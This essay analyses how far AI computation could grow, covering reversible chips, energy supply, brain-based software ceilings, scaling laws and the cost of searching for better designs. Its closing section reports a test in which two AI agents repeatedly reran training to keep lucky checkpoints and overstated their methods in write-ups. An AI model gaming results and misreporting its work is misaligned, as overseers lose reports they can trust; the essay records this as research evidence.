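A computer can use less memory by saving only some states and recomputing the others, but this takes many more steps. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) describe the trade-off in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*. With room for S saved states, a reversible computer can complete 2^(S−1) stages and clear the intermediate states. Each extra saved state doubles the number of stages but nearly triples the work. In Bennett's scheme, 1,024 stages need 11 saved states and 59,049 moves forward or backward.

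These extra moves also release heat unless they happen infinitely slowly, so the best design may still erase something. Suppose a reversible move releases one unit of heat, an erasure releases eight, and the computer has room for four saved states. Thumann and Soloveichik show that the best schedule then makes nine reversible moves and one erasure for every four stages, releasing 17 units of heat. Erasing at every stage would release 36. If an erasure releases less heat than a reversible move, the computer should erase every time.

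Slowness is a serious obstacle to using reversible chips at scale. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. Two such chips then do the work of one fast chip for half the power. If this relationship held, cutting energy a thousandfold at the same total speed would take a thousand times as many chips, so chips would be in short supply instead of energy. AI is better suited to running on many slow chips than most software is, because the chips can work on it in parallel, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains.

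Reversible designs could save energy long before chips get close to Landauer's limit. According to *RENESIS* (2026), switching in CMOS uses about six OOMs more energy than Landauer's minimum, and an irreversible step wastes energy on the scale of that switching energy. A reversible circuit can recover some of it by raising and lowering voltages gradually, with a power supply that takes the charge back. Vaire's Ice River test chip has such a supply on board and used about 30% less energy (0.15 OOMs) than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that released 24 k_BT per junction, about 35 times Landauer's minimum at its own temperature.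 But these circuits must be cooled to a few kelvin, and nobody has built an AI processor from them.

Another approach is to let a physical system settle into the answer instead of calculating it digitally. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that such hardware could run a network for recognising handwritten digits on about 10⁵ k_BT per image, compared with 5 × 10¹² k_BT for a digital chip. That would be a gain of more than 7 OOMs, though for a network with only 26,432 multiplications. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) finds that memory, not arithmetic, determines the minimum energy in such systems, so FLOP per joule may be the wrong unit for them.

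More fundamental limits are too remote to matter for engineering. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to processing about 10⁵⁰ bits a second, and Seth Lloyd later put the maximum at about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd's limit is more than 30 orders of magnitude above a Rubin chip. A computer that reached it would have to use its entire mass as energy for the calculation, and its matter would be in a state like that of the universe just after the Big Bang.

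### More chips and more energy

The other way to get more computation is to build and power more chips. Forethought estimates how far this could go based on energy supply. It estimates that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could perhaps use 100 times as much. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over 5 OOMs. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add another factor of a billion, or 9 OOMs.

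AI's share of electricity use has already risen. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that it was around 0.5% in 2025, so growing to 30% would be a 60-fold increase. This barely changes the total.

The 3,000-fold increase in energy is harder to accept. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. Even if solar panels with 22% efficiency covered the whole planet, oceans included, they would supply only about 1,000 times current energy use. Covering 1% of the surface, an area half the size of Europe, would supply about 10 times current use. If AI took 30% of electricity, the gain would then be about 600-fold, or just under 3 OOMs. Forethought's 5 OOMs is a physical maximum that would leave little room for anything else on Earth.

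### The combined totals

Better software, more efficient chips and more energy multiply one another, so their orders of magnitude add. Forethought takes 12 OOMs for software, a figure based on a comparison with human learning, and rounds its hardware figures down:

| Sources of improvement | Calculation | Total OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Software and chip technology | 12 + 6 | 18 |
| The same, plus chip production with energy captured on Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 |
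| The same, with the Sun's whole output | 12 + 6 + 5 + 9 | 32 |

If chips never get past the CMOS ceiling, the totals are about 14, 19 and 28. The addition also assumes that the best software runs equally well on any hardware, which may be wrong because a machine made of many slow chips suits some algorithms much better than others.

Software improvements can go into existing data centres as soon as someone finds them, but the hardware gains all require manufacturing. A better CMOS design takes months to go through a chip factory, and a replacement for CMOS would need new production equipment and probably new factories. More chips also need more power plants and grid connections. Galileo Research's investor memo *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) puts the wait for a large electrical transformer at more than 160 weeks.

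Forethought's 300,000-fold increase in energy for AI is about 18 doublings. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025. At that rate, 18 doublings would take 31 years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that faster rate, 18 doublings would take 15 years. Very capable AI could speed up construction, for example by designing simpler factories and robots to build them. But even if energy for AI doubled every six months, the increase would take nine years, and reaching the Sun's whole output would take another 30 doublings.

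## How far learning software is from its ceiling

Engineers can compare a chip with Landauer's limit, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on training efficiency, so forecasters start from the human brain, the only system that has learned everything AI research requires. They estimate how much computation a person's learning takes, compare it with the computation used in a training run, and guess how far a learning system could surpass the brain. This method produced the 12 OOMs for software in the combined totals.

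The most detailed estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI system that can do all the research work of an AI company. They attribute 2 to 6 of these to matching the brain and 4 to 10 to surpassing it.

### Catching up with the brain

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a person's learning equals about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, according to *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy.

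Nobody can measure that rate directly, but researchers can estimate it by counting the signals that pass between neurons. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), 0.1 to 1 signals a second through each, and 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 years. The true figure could be higher if a lot of the brain's computing happens inside its cells.

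Forethought assumes that the first system to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than the central estimate for the brain. It widens the gap to 2 to 6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty about both numbers. But Carlsmith's range for the brain produces a gap of 2 to 6 OOMs even if 10²⁸ is exactly right. If the training run could also be ten times larger or smaller, the gap would be 1 to 7 OOMs.

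The comparison also assumes that the finished system does as much useful work per FLOP as a human expert. If it needed 100 times as much computation as a brain to do the same job, it would be further from the ceiling than you would estimate from its training run alone.

The 10²⁴ figure counts only a lifetime's computation, so it leaves out evolution's contribution. A neural network usually starts with random parameters, while a newborn's brain already has structure shaped by natural selection. Forethought estimates that the genome can hold at most about 10⁹ bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses, which is too little for much detailed knowledge. It can still hold a good learning algorithm, and the 10²⁴ figure does not include the computation needed to find one.

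### The real GPT-6 and the assumed one

Forethought's March 2025 estimate of about 12 OOMs started from a hypothetical model called GPT-6. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would increase training computation by the same factor again, to about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 5 OOMs more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Adding the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain gave a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same assumption to estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

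Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is about a hundredth of what Forethought had assumed. It is the highest estimate in Epoch's database, but about half of the notable models there, including many of the newest, have no estimate. The database counts pre-training and fine-tuning, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, so it leaves out earlier experiments.

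The estimate is plausible given the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, 100,000 of them would need 109 days to do the estimated amount of computation.

Forethought's assumption failed because OpenAI stopped enlarging its models at the old rate. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT release up to GPT-4 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to competition, which didn't allow OpenAI the time and compute needed to scale up post-training.

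The size of the gap therefore depends on which training run someone compares with the brain:

| Training run | FLOP | Gap to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI's estimate | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 OOMs |
| First AI to automate AI research, Forethought's assumption | 10²⁸ | 4 OOMs |
| GPT-6, Forethought's assumption in March 2025 | 10²⁹ | 5 OOMs |
| Human-level AI, Davidson's median estimate in 2023 | 10³⁶ | 12 OOMs |

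With the real GPT-6, Forethought's total would be 7 to 13 OOMs, and its midpoint would fall from 12 to 10. That calculation treats GPT-6 Astra as equal to a human expert, but GPT-6 Astra cannot yet do all the research work of an AI company, so its gap is larger than 3 OOMs by an unknown amount.

The last row is so much larger partly because Davidson's 2023 figure is based on the algorithms of the time. Better software reduces the training run that human-level AI will need, which narrows the gap between that AI and the brain by the same number of OOMs. Today's software is therefore further from the ceiling than the software that first automates AI research will be. Forethought adds 3 OOMs to account for this in a version of its model that starts with the AI of 2025, for a total of 9 to 19 OOMs.

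A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP may be feasible within a few years. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP about 20 months after GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Seven gains beyond the brain

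Forethought lists seven ways in which a learning system could be more efficient than a person, and gives a range for each:

| Source of improvement | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of that size | 10–100,000× | 1–5 |
| Less irrelevant data | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Better-quality data | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3–100× | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
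| Better learning rules | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,290× to 9 × 10¹³× | 4–14 |

Davidson and Houlden then cut the upper end from 14 OOMs to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high to them and because some of the gains may overlap. They did not calculate the 10, and they kept it after correcting the sum of the upper ends from 12 to 14. Without the cut, the whole estimate would run from 6 to 20 OOMs. Some reduction is reasonable, since all seven gains are unlikely to be at their maximum together if the errors are independent, but the same reasoning would also raise the lower end.

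The first gain is the largest, and the only one with a detailed calculation behind it. It uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they built with its help:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text. N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. As training computation grows, the loss falls most when N and D increase together, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

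By the rule of twenty data points per parameter, the brain has far too little data. Forethought treats the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assumes it receives one data point a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ in total. At that rate, collecting twenty data points per synapse would take two million 30-year lifetimes.

A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model with 10¹⁴ parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens. Limited model size then adds only 0.007 to the loss, while limited data adds 1.07. A better-balanced model reaches the same loss with about 400 million parameters, 14 billion tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 30,000 times less compute, or 4.5 orders of magnitude, the same gain that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI calculated for Forethought.

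This result is a good reason not to apply the formula to brains, even though the arithmetic is right. GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 60 times as much as this better-balanced model. If the formula held for people, a 30-year-old would predict no better than a language model weaker than GPT-2, which came out in 2019. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the best language models of that year as barely coherent, so people must learn far more from each data point than the formula allows.

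One data point a second may also be too low, because the eyes alone take in much more information than one word each second. If the brain gets a thousand data points a second and uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP, the best-balanced language model would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the loss the formula gives the brain. The brain would already be three times as efficient as that model, and the whole gain would disappear. Forethought warns that the best balance for a brain may be completely different from Chinchilla's, and its range of 1 to 5 OOMs reflects this, but a lower end of zero would be easier to defend.

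Forethought estimates that more relevant data could give a gain of at least 3x, because much of what people learn has little to do with their work. An AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day, a third of the time, on relevant learning, and spent years of school on subjects like poetry and history. Some of the other hours were probably useful too, since people need vision, language and common sense to do research. Language models also learn from broad data.

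On data quality, Forethought notes that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher, and suggests that AI could produce even better teaching material, including demonstrations of superhuman work. But a system might train on a tenth of the data only because another system used far more computation to write and check that data than the first one saved. Forethought mentions this extra computation as a limitation of its model, but does not subtract it from the 3- to 300-fold gain.

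The brain's learning algorithm has to work with slow signals between distant regions and with synapses that each change according to what happens near them. An artificial network can reuse the same parameters in many places and adjust each one according to its effect on the final error. But chips have their own constraints, particularly in moving data to and from memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together. Forethought guesses that a 3- to 100-fold gain would remain after accounting for these disadvantages.

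The estimated gain from human variation is based on the idea that combining the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Forethought equates this with a 3- to 10-fold gain in training efficiency. There is no standard way to convert 100 IQ points into FLOP, because an IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people.

Better learning rules cover everything else that evolution may have missed. Forethought illustrates evolution's poor engineering with a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. An AI could design a learning algorithm too complicated to fit in a genome, or write knowledge directly into a system. The ceiling depends on how much knowledge designers are allowed to write in, so the 30-fold upper limit requires a rule about this, which Forethought does not state.

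Coordination is a different kind of gain from the other six. People have to explain their thoughts in words, while copies of an AI system could exchange their internal states directly. This would make a large group more capable, but it would not reduce the compute needed to train each member. Coordination therefore belongs in the total only if the total measures what a population of AI systems can do.

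Forethought intends the seven gains as upward ones, meaning more capability from the same training computation. The calculation about the brain's lack of data instead gives a downward gain, meaning the same loss from less computation. The 4-OOM gap between a 10²⁸ FLOP training run and a human lifetime is also a downward gain. Adding these numbers together assumes that a method that saves a factor of 10,000 at human level would provide the same factor far above it. The earlier evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with scale suggests that the factor could be quite different.

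### Gains that researchers have measured

Forethought gives one reason to doubt its own upper figures, which is that nobody has seen gains this large. The training computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 100 in three years, and Epoch found no example of a much larger gain. This is weaker evidence against a high ceiling than it looks, because it measures how much less computation is needed to reach the same performance, and a small model has a limited amount of computation to save.

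The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition, shows how large a gain many small changes can produce together. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three in 2025, a 15-fold gain (1.2 OOMs) in about a year. Some of this came from faster code and lower-precision numbers, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in time. Methods that work on a model this small also may not help with frontier models.

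Data efficiency has improved too, but the gains take more computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how well a language model could do with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computation. They repeated the data many times, used much larger models than usual with stronger safeguards against memorising, and averaged the predictions of several models. They extrapolate that this combination would match their baseline's loss with 5.2 times less data. They also trained a single model, an eighth the size of the group, that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. In a separate test on mathematical text, their methods needed 17.5 times less data.

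Large language models now train on 10 trillion tokens or more, about 4 OOMs more than the 10⁹ data points Forethought assumes for a person. A 5.2-fold saving in data covers 0.7 of those OOMs. Kim and colleagues' method also makes it less certain that the brain's small amount of training data is a flaw. They got more out of scarce data by using models that are much too large by the Chinchilla rule, and the brain may do the same. If so, giving a brain more data would help, but shrinking it to fit the rule would make it worse at learning from few examples.

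### A much lower estimate

GATE sets the ceiling for software far below Forethought's. Its text gives a maximum gain of 10⁵ over early-2025 algorithms, but its parameter table lists a default of 10⁴ and a range of 50 to 10⁸ (1.7 to 8 orders of magnitude). GATE calls the number highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it.

Their first argument asks how little computation could train an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It uses a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which implies that fitting n examples smoothly takes at least n × d parameters if the data vary in d independent ways. GATE takes n as 1,000, the number of ImageNet's categories, and d as 40:

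- 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 parameters
- 1,000 images × 400 patches per image = 400,000 data points
- 6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP

One of the best classifiers took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the minimum would be more than 10 OOMs lower.

But the theorem depends on the number of examples, and GATE's calculation has only one image per category. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images. Using that number as n raises the minimum to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and shrinks the gap to 4.4 OOMs. A gap of more than 10 OOMs would require a learner that could recognise any breed of dog after seeing one photograph of it. The calculation assumes that such a learner is possible, which is a large part of what the estimate was supposed to determine.

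The second argument again compares AI with the brain. Davidson's 2023 median estimate for human-level AI, 10³⁶ FLOP, is 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. The third argument, from GATE, extrapolates from past progress. Algorithms for vision and language improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or about 4 OOMs since 2014, and GATE considers another 4 OOMs more likely than not.

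The three arguments therefore give about 10, 12 and 4 OOMs, and GATE's default is the lowest. One reason is that GATE covers only improvements within today's deep learning, whereas Forethought allows for any learning algorithm. Another is that GATE's third argument is about how much progress will probably happen. If another 4 OOMs are more likely than not, the median estimate for the ceiling should be at least 4 OOMs, and it could be much higher.

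GATE's figures will be testable sooner than Forethought's. If software improves by 0.4 OOMs a year, it has gained about 0.8 OOMs since the start of 2025. If it improves 10-fold a year, the Epoch essay's best guess with post-training included, it has gained about 1.9 OOMs, which is more than the bottom of GATE's range and almost half of its default. In GATE's equations, growth slows in proportion as the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks. Under the default, a gain of 1.9 OOMs would therefore have nearly halved the rate of software progress, unless more research spending made up for it.

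Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect even less from software alone. According to Forethought's summary, they doubt that an explosion driven by AI improving its own software would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. Their claim is about progress without more hardware. It could be true even if the ceiling were 16 OOMs away, because researchers can run out of compute for experiments long before they run out of possible improvements.

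### The loss that scaling cannot remove

A second method uses the Chinchilla formula instead of a comparison with the brain. In this formula, the loss never falls below 1.69, however large the model and its dataset. This irreducible loss represents the part of text that even a perfect predictor could not foresee, such as a stranger's name. The rest can be reduced, and the formula gives how large the model and dataset must be to reduce it by a given amount.

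For any amount of computation C, the best model keeps the terms for size and data in a fixed proportion. If α and β are the exponents of N and D, both terms then shrink as

C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the original exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the combined exponent is 0.154. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold therefore takes 1 ÷ 0.154 = 6.5 OOMs of computation. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their refit has a higher irreducible loss, 1.82, and steeper exponents:

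| Fit | α | β | Combined exponent | Tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 6.5 OOMs | 13.0 OOMs |
| Epoch AI's refit (2024) | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 5.6 OOMs | 11.2 OOMs |

The formula has no natural ceiling, because each further tenfold cut in reducible loss requires the same number of OOMs and the reducible loss never reaches zero. The ceiling is about 6 OOMs away if a tenfold cut counts as close enough to perfect, and 11 to 13 if the threshold is a hundredfold cut. The second range includes Forethought's figure of 12, but this is a coincidence that depends on choosing a hundredfold cut as the threshold.

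These compute estimates also assume the training methods of 2022, and better software can change the formula itself. A method that halved both reducible terms at every size would be equivalent to using about 90 times more computation under the original fit, or about 50 times more under the refit. Twelve OOMs of software progress would be equivalent to dividing the reducible loss by 70 to 140.

If the formula held at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of today's largest models, a well-balanced model would have a reducible loss of 0.08 under the original fit and 0.04 under the refit, or 2% to 4% of its total loss. If loss measured intelligence, the best models would therefore have almost nothing left to gain. But this estimate extrapolates the formula more than 10,000-fold beyond the experiments behind it, and developers train GPT-6 Astra and its rivals on more than prediction.

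Small differences in average loss can still matter a great deal. A reduction of 0.07 per token raises the probability a model gives the correct next token by about 7% on average. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, this makes the correct text about 10³⁰ times more probable. Most tokens are easy to predict, so the improvement may be concentrated in a few that depend on understanding, such as the key step in a proof. The average does not show whether a model has improved at predicting those tokens or at predicting punctuation.

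Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans predict the next token of web text less accurately than even small language models, which could do almost none of the work that people do. To reach a low loss, a model must learn a huge number of facts about names, styles and common phrases, many of which are no use for research. Even perfect prediction of human writing might not produce the best answer to a scientific question, because that answer may be one that no person would have written. Post-training already rewards models for solving problems instead of imitating text, so their abilities can improve without any fall in the loss that the Chinchilla formula describes.

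## What it costs to search for better designs

Estimates of how far software is from its theoretical limit don't include the compute needed to find better designs. A far more efficient design may exist but take too much compute to find among the vast number of worse ones. The compute needed depends mostly on how much the searcher knows beforehand, so a useful baseline is a search that uses no prior knowledge and tries every program.

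### Trying every program

Leonid Levin published the standard method of this kind in 1973, as Chedid (2017) recounts in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. A computer runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of its time, and checks every output until one is correct. If some program of l bits solves the problem, then according to Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search takes at most

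2^l × (that program's running time + the time to check its answer).

For a given program of l bits, 2^l is a constant, so Levin search is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor, though that factor doubles with each additional bit of program length.

With 10²⁹ FLOP, about 100 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, a search could test every program up to about 96 bits long, the length of 12 characters of text, if each trial took a single operation. At 10¹⁰ operations per trial, it would reach about 63 bits. Testing an AI design takes far more computation than that. If each trial used as much as training GPT-2, the search would reach only about 25 bits, or three characters.

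More computation hardly helps a search that tries every program, because a thousand times as much computation extends the search to programs only about ten bits longer. A program of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs of that length.

A program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a single instruction for "train a transformer", a good AI design might be short. Choosing such a language puts knowledge into the search, and each bit this removes from the program's length halves the compute needed to find it. Practical search methods need far less compute than a blind search because they use knowledge to skip nearly all the candidates it would try.

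### Searching for proofs

Hutter's algorithm removes the factor of 2^l from the running time. It takes a formal specification of a function and runs three processes in parallel. The first uses 10% of the computer's time to go through all possible proofs and list every program that provably computes the function within a provable time limit. The second uses another 10% to calculate those limits for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest limit found so far, in bursts that double in length. Together, the bursts take up to four times the program's limit, and because this process gets only 80% of the computer's time, the total running time is up to 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 times the limit.

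The algorithm is therefore at most 5 times slower than the fastest provable program, apart from the time needed to find that program and compute its limit. Finding it takes up to

40 × 2^(length of the proof + 1) × a term that grows with the square of that length.

For a proof of 1,000 bits, the first two factors alone give about 10³⁰³ steps, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations Lloyd estimates for the entire history of the universe. This number of steps doesn't grow with the input, so on large enough inputs it becomes a negligible part of the total. Hutter used matrix multiplication as an example. In 2002 nobody knew whether a method taking about n² log n steps existed. If one did, his algorithm would come within a factor of 5 of it on huge matrices, even if nobody had discovered the method. OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be below 9/4 has since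 ruled that method out.

Even with unlimited computation, Hutter's algorithm would not find a better AI design unless someone wrote down exactly what the design should do. Hutter notes that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, and nobody has a formal specification of the ability to do research.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, searches for a proof that rewriting part of its own code would bring more expected reward than continuing to search, and makes the change once it finds one. It can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, groups Gödel machines with brute-force methods, which he considers infeasible in practice. He contrasts them with systems that use scientific skill to engineer and test their own replacements.

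Proof search has a further limit that more computation cannot overcome. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* studies programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. For any such predictor, it is easy to construct a sequence that it always gets wrong, by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each bit it predicts. The program that does this is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that eventually learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore contain about n bits itself, because a much simpler one would fail on the sequence constructed from the opposite of its predictions.

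Suppose a proof exists that some predictor masters every sequence up to a million bits. A short program could go through all proofs in order and print the first predictor with such a proof. The program would need only about 20 bits to store the number one million, plus a fixed amount of code for checking proofs, so the predictor's complexity would be no more than that total. But Legg showed that its complexity must be about a million bits, so no such proof exists. The same argument applies to every n above a moderate size that depends on the axioms.

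Legg's result concerns guarantees about all sequences up to a given complexity. AI companies don't need such guarantees, because their engineers judge designs by testing them. But the result means that requiring proof of very general ability would rule out the most powerful predictors, even though they exist.

### What evolution's search cost

Evolution found human intelligence without any proofs. It was also far from blind, because it kept small improvements and built on them. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation this took, by adding up the activity of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history:

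- 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ FLOP a second each = 10²⁵ FLOP a second
- 10²⁵ FLOP a second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The time is roughly a billion years, which is 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds before rounding down. The other two numbers describe nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons each. Cotra used them as the typical ancestor because there are so many of them. About 10²¹ nematodes together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. That is slightly more than today's seven or eight billion people perform at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, and the human population was much smaller for most of history.

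Cotra's total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 10¹⁴ times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly the efficiency of today's best chips, that much computation would use as much energy as the world now uses in 16 million years. A blind search would need far more compute. With 10⁴¹ FLOP and one operation per trial, Levin's method would only get through programs of about 136 bits, while the human genome can hold up to about 10⁹ bits.

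The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and intelligence only where it helps with those, so a search aimed at intelligence might need much less compute. But Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems. Anyone who repeated the search on a computer would also have to simulate the environments the animals lived in, or find tests that favour the same abilities and take less compute.

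Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that every intelligent species will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however rarely this happens, because nobody is on the other planets to notice the failure. Our existence therefore doesn't show that 10⁴¹ FLOP is usually enough. If intelligence evolves on only one Earth-like planet in a million, the search would take an expected 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

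Some evidence avoids this bias. The ancestors of octopuses and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago, and octopuses developed large nervous systems and problem-solving skills independently. Humans would exist even if this had not happened, so it suggests that intelligence of that level evolves fairly easily. It is much weaker evidence about the final steps to human-level reasoning, which have happened only once on Earth. The weight this bias deserves also depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed.

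Even an exact figure for the compute evolution used would be a poor guide to how much is needed to reach the limits of intelligence. AI researchers start from designs that already work, which should make their search take much less compute, but the limits may be far above the brain, which could make it take more.

### Search with feedback

Training a neural network is a search too. A network with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each has 2^(8 × 10¹²) possible settings, far more than anyone could try. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and does so for all parameters at once. This takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, while measuring the effect of each parameter separately would take a trillion runs.

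The method requires quantities that can change gradually, so it can adjust the parameters of an LSTM but can't determine whether a transformer would have been better. To compare designs, researchers usually have to train each one, and each full training run yields a single score.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated this process with a method now called neural architecture search. One network proposed designs for image classifiers, the system trained each one, and the network learned to propose more designs like the successful ones. The search trained 12,800 small classifiers on 800 chips and found one about as accurate as the best human design of the time. Later methods reduced the compute about a thousandfold by letting candidates share trained parameters, but they still searched among building blocks that people had chosen.

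Language models widen the search to anything someone can write as code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to generate changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. The model's knowledge of programming steers the search towards programs that make sense, as a well-chosen language does in Levin's method. Genewein and colleagues mention that AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved circuits in Google's chips. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one routine used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%, or 0.004 OOMs.

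The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. It builds a branching archive of agents that modify their own code, and uses their scores on two programming benchmarks to decide which to keep (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, which makes the search feasible, but an improvement on the benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks. Parts of the search process also stay fixed.

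### AI agents as researchers

The most ambitious approach is to have AI agents do a researcher's whole job, from the idea to the finished experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October 2026, describes a test of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. Neither had internet access, and their target was the gain from a method that people had published too recently for either model to have seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced that method, which uses written feedback on failed attempts, such as program error messages, while the usual methods learn only from a score.

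GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it also slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, kept the luckiest results, and made their methods look better than they were in their write-ups. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

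A lack of ideas is only part of the explanation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later and whose training data probably included the human method, still did not match it. Neither did Fable 5 when given the paper's text. The test covers only one method, so the percentages are weak evidence of what agents would achieve on average. The test also used little compute by industry standards. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip, 3,000 GPU-hours come to about 10²² FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training.

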